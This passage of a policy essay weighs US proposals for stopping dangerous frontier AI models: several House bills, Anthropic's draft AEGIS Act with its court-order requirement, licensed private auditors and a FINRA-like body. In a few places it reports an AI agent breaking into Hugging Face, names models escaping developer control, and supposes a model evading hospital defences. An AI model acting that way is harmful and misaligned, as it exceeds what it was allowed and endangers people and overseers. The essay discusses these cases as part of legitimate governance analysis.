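The MONITOR Act is the only one of the four with a full licensing system. Schiff argued in October that companies' profit motive is too strong for them to police themselves, and that a company which puts safety first risks falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Hashim and colleagues think his bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But under the bill, a company that heard nothing from the government could no longer release its model.

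An official who wanted to hurt a company could do so by never deciding its application. The company would have no refusal to challenge, and reporters would have no explanation to read. The company could sue over the delay, but it would lose sales while the case went on. Such delays would defeat much of the purpose of making the regulator answer to the President, because voters have trouble blaming anyone when no decision has been made.

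The American AI Security Act deals with this by setting a deadline. The NSA has 30 days to review a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and may take another 30. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may release the model. A disfavoured company therefore waits two months at most, provided the review is really complete and the company can carry out the recommendations.

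The deadline creates the opposite problem with a favoured company, because the NSA could let its model through by doing nothing. A short-staffed NSA could also let every company's models through by accident. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring the NSA's director to take responsibility by signing a public statement whenever a deadline passes without a decision.

#### The most powerful version

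Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills they compare. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff. The other two bills rely on private auditors. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs promising civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority", and describes the federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

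The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. That is a lot of power for a centre that lost two directors in 2026, neither of whom the Senate had voted on. If the final bill keeps the director an ordinary Commerce Department appointee, it should at least require the Secretary to sign any such limit.

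The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. During that time, the Secretary could stop a model with hardly any of the standards meant to guide that decision in place.

### The Under Secretary whom nobody confirms

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model and would give almost all its other powers to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Under Secretary would write the rules for companies' safety plans, receive their incident reports and license the private auditors who check them.

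The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates this post in one line of its definitions, under which the Secretary "shall" appoint the Under Secretary. The line does not mention the President or the Senate. Other under secretaries in the department, including the one in charge of export controls, need Senate confirmation. The difference may simply come from the bill's history. According to DLA Piper, an earlier draft from June gave a similar role to a CAISI director appointed by the Secretary. A director's job sounds less senior than an under secretary's.

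At a confirmation hearing, senators can ask nominees about their investments and make them promise to testify later or to publish test results. Under the July text, senators would have no vote on the person who writes the country's frontier-AI rules, and Lutnick could choose that person alone.

Appointment by the Secretary also creates a legal risk, because a Secretary acting alone may appoint only inferior officers. The Under Secretary would probably qualify as one if the Secretary can dismiss him or her at will and overrule his or her decisions. The bill could remove most of the doubt by expressly giving the Secretary both powers. If a court found that the Under Secretary's decisions were final, the appointment would be invalid, and an auditor who had lost a licence could demand a new decision from a properly appointed official. Nomination by the President and confirmation by the Senate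 would remove the problem.

The July version would let the regulator's head start sooner, because an appointee of the Secretary would not have to wait for Senate confirmation, which often takes months. This matters because the Under Secretary must issue three sets of rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. But Congress could let an acting official begin the work, or start the 180 days when the Senate confirms someone, so the delay is not a good reason to give up the confirmation hearing permanently.

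Trahan's revision does not seem to have changed any of this. She published a summary on 19 November of a bill that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal rules, but she had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. None of these accounts mentions Senate confirmation, so the July wording remains the best guide.

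### Can the President dictate the decision?

If a law lets "the Secretary" block a model, the President might still want to make that decision. In *Slaughter* the Court ruled on who may dismiss an official, which is not quite the same as ruling on who may make that official's decisions.

In 1833, Andrew Jackson wanted to take the government's money out of the Bank of the United States, but the law gave that power to the Treasury Secretary, William Duane, who refused. Rather than sign the order himself, Jackson dismissed Duane and appointed Roger Taney, who signed it. The Senate censured Jackson and later rejected Taney's nomination, but by then Taney had run the Treasury for nine months.

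Many lawyers think this is still the law. In their view, the President may argue with, threaten or dismiss the Secretary, but the decision belongs to the official Congress named. Chief Justice Taft came close to this view in *Myers*, despite being one of the strongest defenders of the power to dismiss. He wrote that Congress may give some duties so specifically to one officer that it is doubtful whether the President can overrule that officer in a particular case. He added that when officials decide cases much as judges do, the President should not interfere with their decisions but may dismiss them afterwards.

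Others think that a President who is responsible for all executive power must be able to use it directly. *Slaughter* helps their case, because Roberts objected to an assistant using the President's power against the President's wishes. Trump already moved in this direction in February 2025 with an executive order that made the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law binding on everyone in the executive branch, including the agencies that Congress had tried to make independent.

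Kagan took a position between these two. She thought that when a law gives power to a cabinet secretary, courts should usually read it as letting the President direct how the secretary uses that power, unless Congress provides otherwise. But she made an exception for individual cases that an agency decides after a formal hearing, where she thought a President's involvement would be improper. This exception might cover most AI licensing decisions. The President could direct the regulator in setting a safety test for every developer, but might not be able to direct its decision on whether one company's model had passed.

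Congress can strengthen that distinction by requiring a formal hearing before the regulator refuses a license. The APA restricts private contact between the decision-maker and interested outsiders during such hearings. In 1993 a federal appeals court held in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* that these outsiders include the President and White House staff. The White House had allegedly pressed a committee of senior officials to allow logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl. The Supreme Court has not adopted this rule, and lawyers for a future President would surely argue that *Slaughter* undermines it.

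An emergency order leaves more room for pressure. The July FRONTIER text requires a written finding from the Secretary that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so an order signed only by the President would not meet the statute's terms. Neither would a statement from the Secretary that cited only the President's instruction. But a President determined to halt a model will probably find a Secretary willing to write an adequate finding. In practice, the statute slows the President down and creates a document, and perhaps a resignation, that the public can see.

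Congress could instead give the President an open way to overrule the official, as it did for exports of nuclear fuel. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unanimously refused to let uranium go to a power station at Tarapur in India. The law allowed President Carter to authorise the shipment by executive order and gave Congress time to stop it. Carter signed the order, the House voted against it, and the Senate let it stand by two votes. An AI law could similarly let the President reverse a refusal only by signing a public order that gives reasons. Everyone would then know who made the decision, which is what supporters of presidential control say they most want.

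### Favouritism

Opponents worry that a President would use the power to reward friends and punish critics, and events in November 2026 gave them an example. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November. Trump then lobbied the company's directors, who reinstated Huang 11 days later, according to Lau and colleagues. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a customer suspected of smuggling chips. A spokesman for Lutnick's department said it had followed proper procedure, and nobody has shown otherwise. But under two of the four bills, Lutnick would decide which models to block.

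Supporters of presidential control usually point first to Senate confirmation. It keeps out some bad candidates, and the Democratic majority could refuse to confirm a new Secretary who would not promise to publish contacts with AI companies. But the Senate votes only once, before the official has decided anything, as it did with Lutnick in February 2025. If it rejects a successor, the President can generally use an acting official for 210 days or more, which is a long time given how quickly AI develops.

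Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on the use of the power (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, July summary). If all the orders had gone to one company, a committee could notice and call the Secretary to explain. It would be much less likely to notice a Secretary protecting a friend's dangerous model, because there would be no order to review. The bill already requires auditors to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could learn of most such cases by requiring the Secretary to report each warning that led to no action.

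Published standards make favours harder to hide, though they do not prevent them. Under the July text, the strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Under Secretary may raise those thresholds. An Under Secretary who wanted to help a company with revenue of $7 billion could raise the revenue threshold to $8 billion, and the company would no longer need an ongoing safety assessment. But he or she would have to propose the change publicly, take comments and wait at least 180 days after publishing the final rule, which would give rivals plenty of time to work out which company it was meant to help. The new figure would also have to fit the bill's aim of covering the developers who pose catastrophic risks.

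Standards give less protection in an individual case that calls for judgment. The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable safety as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest officials could disagree about whether the same test results meet that definition, so a dishonest one could easily write a plausible explanation.

Elections are the last check, and the whole argument for presidential control depends on them. Some evidence suggests that voters now care enough about AI for it to affect their vote. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of those in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The new Democratic majorities have already promised hearings and subpoenas. But few people would change their vote for President because one company got a licence and another did not, and a favour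 may take years to come to light. Trump cannot run again in 2028, so voters who object to how he treats AI companies before then could punish only his party's next candidate.

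## The case for requiring a judge's order before a model is halted

The President cannot dismiss federal judges, who keep their posts until they die, resign or are impeached and removed. *Slaughter* did not change that. Some people would therefore leave the regulator's head under the President's control but bar the head from halting a model without a judge's order. The Commerce Secretary could request one.

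The most detailed version of this idea is Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, dated 29 September 2026. Anthropic shared it privately with a few congressional offices, and *Politico* published it on 16 October. The law would regulate Anthropic itself, and the draft came three months after the export directive against the company.

### How the draft would work

The process can start with an independent evaluator, an outside auditor whom the developer may pay as long as the fee does not depend on the result. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

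The Commerce Secretary must then approve an application in writing. According to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the department must make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator said. It must also show why no milder measure would prevent the disaster. The application goes to the federal district court in Washington.

The judge may halt the model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out the framework behind the draft, names a fourth danger, AI that automates AI research and so amplifies the other three. The draft does not include this fourth danger as a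 ground for a halt.

The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, so the department's view must be more than reasonable to prevail. The judge must also consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. An order can stop the developer's internal use of a model as well as its release.

The draft would stop any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk.

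The draft had no sponsor in Congress when *Politico* reported it. Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised to rewrite the part on state laws because it was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November the law firm Baker Botts still called the bill an "early, private draft" in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and nobody in Congress appears to have introduced it since.

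Anthropic's position has also moved. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and states could set stricter rules. The government could block a model if its abilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. That test sounds much easier to meet than one requiring an imminent disaster. It is unclear whether a judge would still have to approve the block.

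### What a judge adds

To get a judge's order in June, officials would have had to put their evidence against Anthropic's models in writing and have someone swear to it. Secrecy need not prevent this, because judges can read classified evidence in private.

A judge can also correct a technical mistake, such as the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic could disable a model already installed on military systems. Under the draft, the government would have to defend such a claim before halting a model.

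Requiring a judge's order also makes an official's threats less effective. If an official can halt a model by signing a letter, the threat alone may be enough to make developers do what the official asks. Developers have less reason to give in when the official would have to go to court and has no evidence to present.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, accepts part of this argument, although he prefers the FRONTIER Act. In comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says that even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the emergency power if they didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. The digital rights group EFF shares Anthropic's distrust, saying the administration has "repeatedly singled out one AI company for arbitrary, heavy-handed rules and sanctions".

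But the draft may not prevent a repeat of June. Cimino says it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. The Commerce Department runs the export controls that Lutnick used, and the draft's ban on suspending models applies only to other departments. Lutnick could perhaps send the same letter again without a judge's order. To do what its supporters want, the draft needs to say that the Commerce Department cannot use an export licence to impose a halt that would otherwise require a court order.

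### Existing laws that send the agency to court

Cimino compares the draft with the law on urgent dangers at work. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an inspector who finds a trench about to collapse cannot close the site, so the Labor Secretary has to ask a district court for an order. The Secretary must show that the danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the ordinary procedures can remove it. The judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the employer, for at most five days.

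In mines, by contrast, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out immediately, and the mine's operator can challenge the order afterwards. Congress has therefore chosen both approaches for workplaces, and it requires a court order first where a few hours' delay is usually less deadly.

The Federal Trade Commission can go to court when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law or about to. To get a preliminary injunction, it must show that the injunction would serve the public interest, given the FTC's chances of winning and the harm to each side. In fraud cases, judges often freeze a company's assets within days, sometimes before the company knows about the case. A contested merger takes longer. In June 2023, the FTC asked a judge to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard. The judge granted a temporary order the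 next day, held a five-day hearing, and refused the injunction about four weeks after the FTC filed.

The Food and Drug Administration also needs a court to seize unsafe or mislabelled products. Government lawyers file a complaint, the court issues a warrant and US marshals take the goods. To get the warrant, the government needs only probable cause, roughly what the police need for a search warrant. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), a case about a food supplement, the Supreme Court held that the owner has no right to a hearing before the seizure. If the owner contests the seizure, the government must prove at trial that the product was more likely than not unsafe or mislabelled, a process that can take months.

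Preparing a seizure case can take weeks, so Congress lets the agency detain suspect food on its own authority for up to 30 days while it goes to court.

All three laws set an easier test for a quick temporary order than for a final one, and none requires the agency to show that dozens of people may die. Anthropic's draft is stricter about the harm the agency must show, but it could keep the $1 billion threshold for a long halt and still let a judge order a short one on less proof.

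The workplace law also offers a remedy when an official protects a friend by not going to court. If the Labor Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to seek an order, a worker in danger can sue to make the Secretary seek one. An AI law could give the same right to the evaluator who reported the risk.

### The critics' objections

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thinks the draft would protect the public less than existing law does. He calls its test for a halt "an absurdly high bar". Cimino replies that the threshold comes from California law. The numbers do, but California uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for, which only have to be foreseeable and material. The draft requires the risk to be imminent, which is much harder to show, and a dangerous model keeps running if the test isn't met.

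Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the threshold would not have covered, for example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody died and the damage was below $1 billion. This goes a little too far, because the test is about what a model may do next. An agent that has broken into one company might be about to break into a power grid. But the department would have to prove that while it was still finding out what had happened.

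Calvin also objects that the judge must consider the harm a halt would cause but is not told to consider the harm of letting the model run. A judge might take this one-sided list as a hint that Congress cared more about the developer's losses, though a defender could say that a judge who has found an imminent risk of 50 deaths has already considered the danger of letting the model run. Judges ordinarily weigh the harm on both sides before granting an injunction, and the draft could require the same here.

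Another worry is that judges know little about AI. The draft makes this worse by never letting the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model, so each judge would have to decide that without one. But judges already rule on some agency requests without deferring to the agency. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court told them not to defer to the labour board's preliminary views when the board asks for an injunction. A judge can also appoint an independent expert, but that takes time, so it helps much more with a long halt than with one the government needs immediately.

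The loss of other powers is harder to defend. According to Mowshowitz, eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to stop it from testing more advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. The draft would probably rule out such an order if the order were based on catastrophic risk. Cimino says Anthropic will make clear that states keep a role in regulating "a lab's capacity to shut down a model". That might let a state require developers to have an off switch, but not order them to use it.

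The same problem arises within the federal government. If the Department of Homeland Security discovered a dangerous model, it would have to persuade the Commerce Secretary to apply for an order. The Secretary would need a judge's approval to stop the model but could keep it running by refusing to apply, so a President who wanted to protect a friend's company would need only the Secretary's help.

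### An attack on a Friday evening

Suppose that at 6 pm on a Friday an evaluator finds that criminals are using a developer's newest model to break into hospital networks in three states. Each time a hospital blocks the attack, the model writes new code to get around the block.

The developer can close the criminals' accounts within minutes, and most developers would. The law matters if the criminals keep opening new accounts and the developer refuses to switch the model off for everyone else.

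The evaluator may lawfully wait until Monday evening to report this, or later if the assessment is not finished. Even if the evaluator phones the Commerce Department at once, officials must explain in writing why the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion, and why closing accounts is not enough. This may be difficult, as the WannaCry attack shows. It hit British hospitals on Friday 12 May 2017 and spread around the world. Estimates of its total cost ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion, so even with hindsight it is unclear whether it passed the draft's financial threshold.

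If the Secretary signs at midnight and government lawyers file at 3 am, a judge might rule by noon on Saturday. The Washington court has moved this fast before. On Saturday 15 March 2025 it received a lawsuit over deportation flights soon after 1 am, and Chief Judge James Boasberg issued his first order before 10 am.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the halt could begin at midnight, when the Secretary signed. Asking a judge therefore adds about 12 hours if everything goes well. If the evaluator waits until Monday, the department takes another day and the judge wants to hear from the developer, the model could still be running on Thursday. The judge would cause only part of that delay, and Congress could shorten the rest by requiring evaluators to report an attack in progress immediately.

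A judge who rules on Saturday morning may hear only the government's side, which makes mistakes more likely. The court that approves secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents also usually hears only the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, all of which judges had approved. A judge who heard only from the Commerce Department in June might well have approved its order too.

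Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and the developer to be able to challenge that quickly in court afterwards. But the developer would have to bring the case, and its model would stay off in the meantime. Congress could instead let the Secretary halt a model for 72 hours, after which the developer could switch it back on unless a judge had extended the halt. Similarly, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the Attorney General authorise surveillance immediately in an emergency but requires an application to the court within seven days.

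This would still let one dismissible official stop a model alone, which Anthropic's draft is meant to prevent, but the halt would last only three days. The law would also have to forbid a second halt based on the same evidence, or the Secretary could renew the halt every three days. The hospitals would get their halt at midnight on Friday. If the rule had also covered export licences in June, Anthropic could have restored its models on Monday evening unless the Commerce Department had persuaded a judge to keep them off.

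## The case for licensed private auditors between government and developers

Some people who have given up on an independent agency want private auditors to do part of the regulator's work, supervised by a government department, because auditors, like judges, cannot be dismissed by the President. Auditors can also start work inside an AI company long before any dispute, whereas a judge learns about a model only when someone files a case.

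Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for licensed private auditors a month after *Slaughter*. The usual reasons for using them had been that they can work faster and pay better than agencies. He thinks the government's treatment of Anthropic added a better reason. A Secretary directs a department's staff every day, but would deal with an auditor only occasionally, such as when its licence came up for review, and could not dismiss its head by letter.

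Auditors could also tell the public more. In June, outsiders had to trust either the government, which had not disclosed its evidence about Fable 5, or the company selling the model. An auditor who had already tested it could have given a third account. That would not have stopped Lutnick, and Wilf-Townsend accepts that national security reviews should stay with the government. But he expects political abuse to be harder if independent experts do the routine testing. He is concerned about favouritism as well as punishment, because a few AI companies may become national champions that a President wants to protect.

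### Measuring and deciding

Fathom, a non-profit organisation that promotes private auditors, more sharply separates measuring how dangerous a model is from deciding what to do about it. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, proposes that accredited private testers do most of the measuring and report to CAISI. Elected politicians and their appointees would decide how much danger is too much, and whether to fine a company or halt its model. If the findings were widely available, a state or Congress could act on them when the President would not.

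Fathom has a stake in the idea of licensed private auditors. One of its staff wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, in the Washington Examiner, that they and their colleagues had developed the idea a decade ago, and Fathom has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would put it into federal law.

The bill divides the work less clearly than Freedman does. Auditors would apply its definition of acceptable safety, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. An auditor can measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, but cannot determine by testing whether faster drug research is worth that risk. To keep to Freedman's division, the government would have to set the acceptable level of risk by rule and ask the auditor only whether a model exceeds it.

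### Competing auditors under the FRONTIER Act

The bill calls its auditors independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for a licence would propose its own tests to the Under Secretary for AI Security, describe its staff's qualifications and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Licensed IVOs could therefore use different methods, and Freedman expects competition between them to improve the tests.

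Only "very large" developers, about five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would have to hire an IVO. The IVO could see unredacted records, question staff, and assess models that the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether that is enough. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

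A bad report carries no automatic penalty. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or not filing the required responses. But a developer that meets these requirements and still has inadequate precautions has not broken this part of the bill. The Secretary could halt the model only if the risk was catastrophic and imminent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has a similar concern about outside testers in general, saying they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

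#### Where the President could still interfere

The President would appoint none of an IVO's leaders, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses it. The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. Some are fairly concrete, such as a misleading application, but others leave more room for judgment, such as a finding that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. An Under Secretary who wanted to punish an IVO for criticising a friend's company would probably use one of the findings that leave more room for judgment.

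Revoking a licence is still harder than dismissing an official. Under the APA, an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem first, and the IVO could challenge the decision in court. *Slaughter* took away comparable protection from commissioners but did not affect licences. The APA makes an exception when public safety requires faster action, and the government would probably invoke it. An Under Secretary could also avoid having to revoke a licence by never granting one to a troublesome applicant.

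The President can also put pressure on auditors through security clearances. An IVO testing whether a model can help with weapons or hacking may need classified information, and the President controls access to it. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he disliked. District judges struck down the orders against the four firms that sued, but an auditor might lose months of work before winning such a case.

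The bill makes it harder to hide a report than to ignore it. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the IVOs' reports and their warnings about imminent risks, so a Commerce Secretary would struggle to bury a warning if an attorney general from the other party had signed up. The bill would not let the attorneys general halt a model, but they could sue a developer that had denied the auditor access.

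### One self-regulatory body

The alternative is a single private body that every frontier developer must join. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit corporation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its decisions. Google proposed something similar for AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for it in an essay in July. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House plan Bessent had helped to develop followed the same model, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

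The most detailed public design is in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which follows Thomas's April proposal of the idea. The proposed body would write safety rules, test models before release and audit developers. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board by two or three. A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, and the supervising government agency could veto the choice. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

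Thomas would put the supervising agency in the Commerce Department and build it around CAISI, since the SEC has no experience testing AI models. The agency would have to approve every rule and could write its own if the private body failed to act. A developer could appeal the board's decisions to the agency and then to a federal court.

He would fund the body through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to stop paying. The money would also let the body hire engineers at about $1 million a year, which he says Congress would never allow for civil servants. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency most of the same advantages. It has already given some of them to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator that sets its own pay scale and is funded by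 fees from banks.

| | Competing IVOs (July FRONTIER text) | One self-regulatory body (Thomas's design) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | Each IVO chooses its own | Developers elect the industry members; both groups on the board approve the independent members |
| Who pays | Probably the developer that hires it | Companies that sell computing power |
| Who authorises it | The Under Secretary, by licence | Congress, by statute |
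| Who can drop it | The developer can switch to another IVO; the Under Secretary can revoke the licence | Developers cannot leave; only the board can remove its members |
| Where the President can apply pressure | Licences, security clearances and the decision whether to act on a report | Vetoes of independent board members, rules and budgets; decisions on appeal |

A developer that dislikes its IVO can look for a more lenient one, which it could not do if a single body oversaw every developer. But a developer that gained influence over that body could weaken the audit rules for the whole industry. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the plan but cites an earlier complaint in the same publication that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable and hold powers that belong to government.

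### How much power a private body may hold

The private nondelegation doctrine limits Congress's freedom to give government power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working hours for everyone else in the industry. Congress then passed a law under which boards of producers could only propose coal prices, and a government commission could approve or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

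The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private non-profit calculates how much a federal programme needs to subsidise phone and internet services, and telephone companies must pay that amount. The challengers said that the Federal Communications Commission rubber-stamped the figures. The Court upheld the arrangement by six to three, because the commission appoints the non-profit's board, sets the rules it must follow and has the final say on the amount.

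An IVO that tests models and writes reports is well within these limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could warn the Secretary of an imminent danger, but only the Secretary could order a halt, and would not have to agree with the IVO. The objection would be much stronger if Congress banned the release of any model without an IVO's certificate, because a private company could then keep a product off the market and the developer would have no public official to appeal to.

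#### *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

A self-regulatory body faces more legal risk from *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah broker, of continuing to break an earlier order about how it treated customers' money, and had begun a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. Brokers generally must belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion would have closed most of Alpine's business at once. The SEC could have reversed the decision, but perhaps only after the firm had collapsed.

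The court ruled two to one that Alpine would probably win its private nondelegation claim, and stopped FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. It let the proceeding continue, though Judge Justin Walker would have halted it entirely. The ruling was preliminary and covered only fast-track expulsions, so it left FINRA's other powers in place.

Suppose the AI body's private staff find that a company's only model has failed a safety test, and they order the model off the market that evening. Under *Alpine*, the company would have a good argument that a public official must review the order before it takes effect. A larger developer with other models to sell might have a weaker case, since it could stay in business while waiting for review. In an emergency, the easiest way to avoid the problem is for the private staff to recommend a halt and the official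 to sign the order.

Rules need a similar check. In 2022 another federal appeals court struck down a law giving a private authority power over horse racing, because the FTC could reject the authority's rules only if they were inconsistent with the law. A few weeks later, Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules, and courts then accepted that part of the arrangement. Thomas would likewise let the supervising agency change the AI body's rules, with public comment and court review to discourage political meddling.

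A private body is constitutionally safer when a government official can overrule it, but after *Slaughter* the President can dismiss nearly any official with that power. Giving that official the last word on every model would satisfy the courts, but it would also leave the President in control of the decisions the private board was meant to protect. The board would still help, because the official would have to overrule it openly. Wilf-Townsend thinks complete independence is neither possible nor desirable.

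#### Morgan's objection

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets, thinks FINRA is unconstitutional. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without having been appointed in the way the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. In his view, an AI body modelled on FINRA would have the same defect, and closer supervision would not fix it.

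Courts have not accepted this argument, and the majority in *Alpine* left the question undecided. FINRA's defenders can reply that an officer must hold a government position, and that FINRA's staff work for a private corporation that Congress did not create.

Thomas's AI body could not rely on that reply so easily, because Congress would create it. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government, although Congress had declared that it was not. Congress had set up Amtrak to serve public goals, and the government permanently controlled the appointment of most of its directors. The accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* was also formally a private non-profit, but the SEC appointed its members, and both sides accepted that those members were government officers.

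Thomas gives the government only a veto over new independent members, which helps keep the body private. But he suggests that Congress name the original members in the statute. If a court decided that these members were officers, naming them this way would be unlawful, because Congress cannot appoint officers itself. The rule that only the board can remove its members would probably fail as well. The President could then dismiss the board, and the body would lose the independence Thomas wants for it.

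Morgan's objection is much weaker against IVOs that only test and report. An accountant hired by a company to check its books doesn't become a government officer, even if the law requires the check.

Congress can therefore leave private bodies to design tests, run them, publish the results and propose rules. A public official should make the final decision on any binding rule, fine, license refusal or order to halt, and on who may work as an auditor. The official also needs enough staff to understand the evidence, because legal authority over auditors gives little practical control to an official who can't tell a good audit from a bad one.

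### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose its own IVO. It forbids basing the fee for a separate yearly audit on the audit's result, but leaves most of the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. An auditor paid a fixed fee still has a reason to please the client, who decides whether to hire it again. Wilf-Townsend points to the credit rating agencies, whose mistakes contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The companies selling risky securities had usually chosen and paid the agencies that rated those securities.

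The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They described the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

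The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the rest to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements as a check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The same audit firms often worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the choice of auditors does not fully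 explain the difference.

This is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their auditors without other checks. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Copying only the random assignment might achieve much less.

It also provides little evidence on whether an AI audit can be accurate. Nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way a technician can remeasure the particles in a chimney and get roughly the right answer, and two honest auditors may disagree about it. CAISI could still repeat some of an IVO's narrower tests, such as checking whether a model can break into a particular computer system, and investigate large differences in the results.

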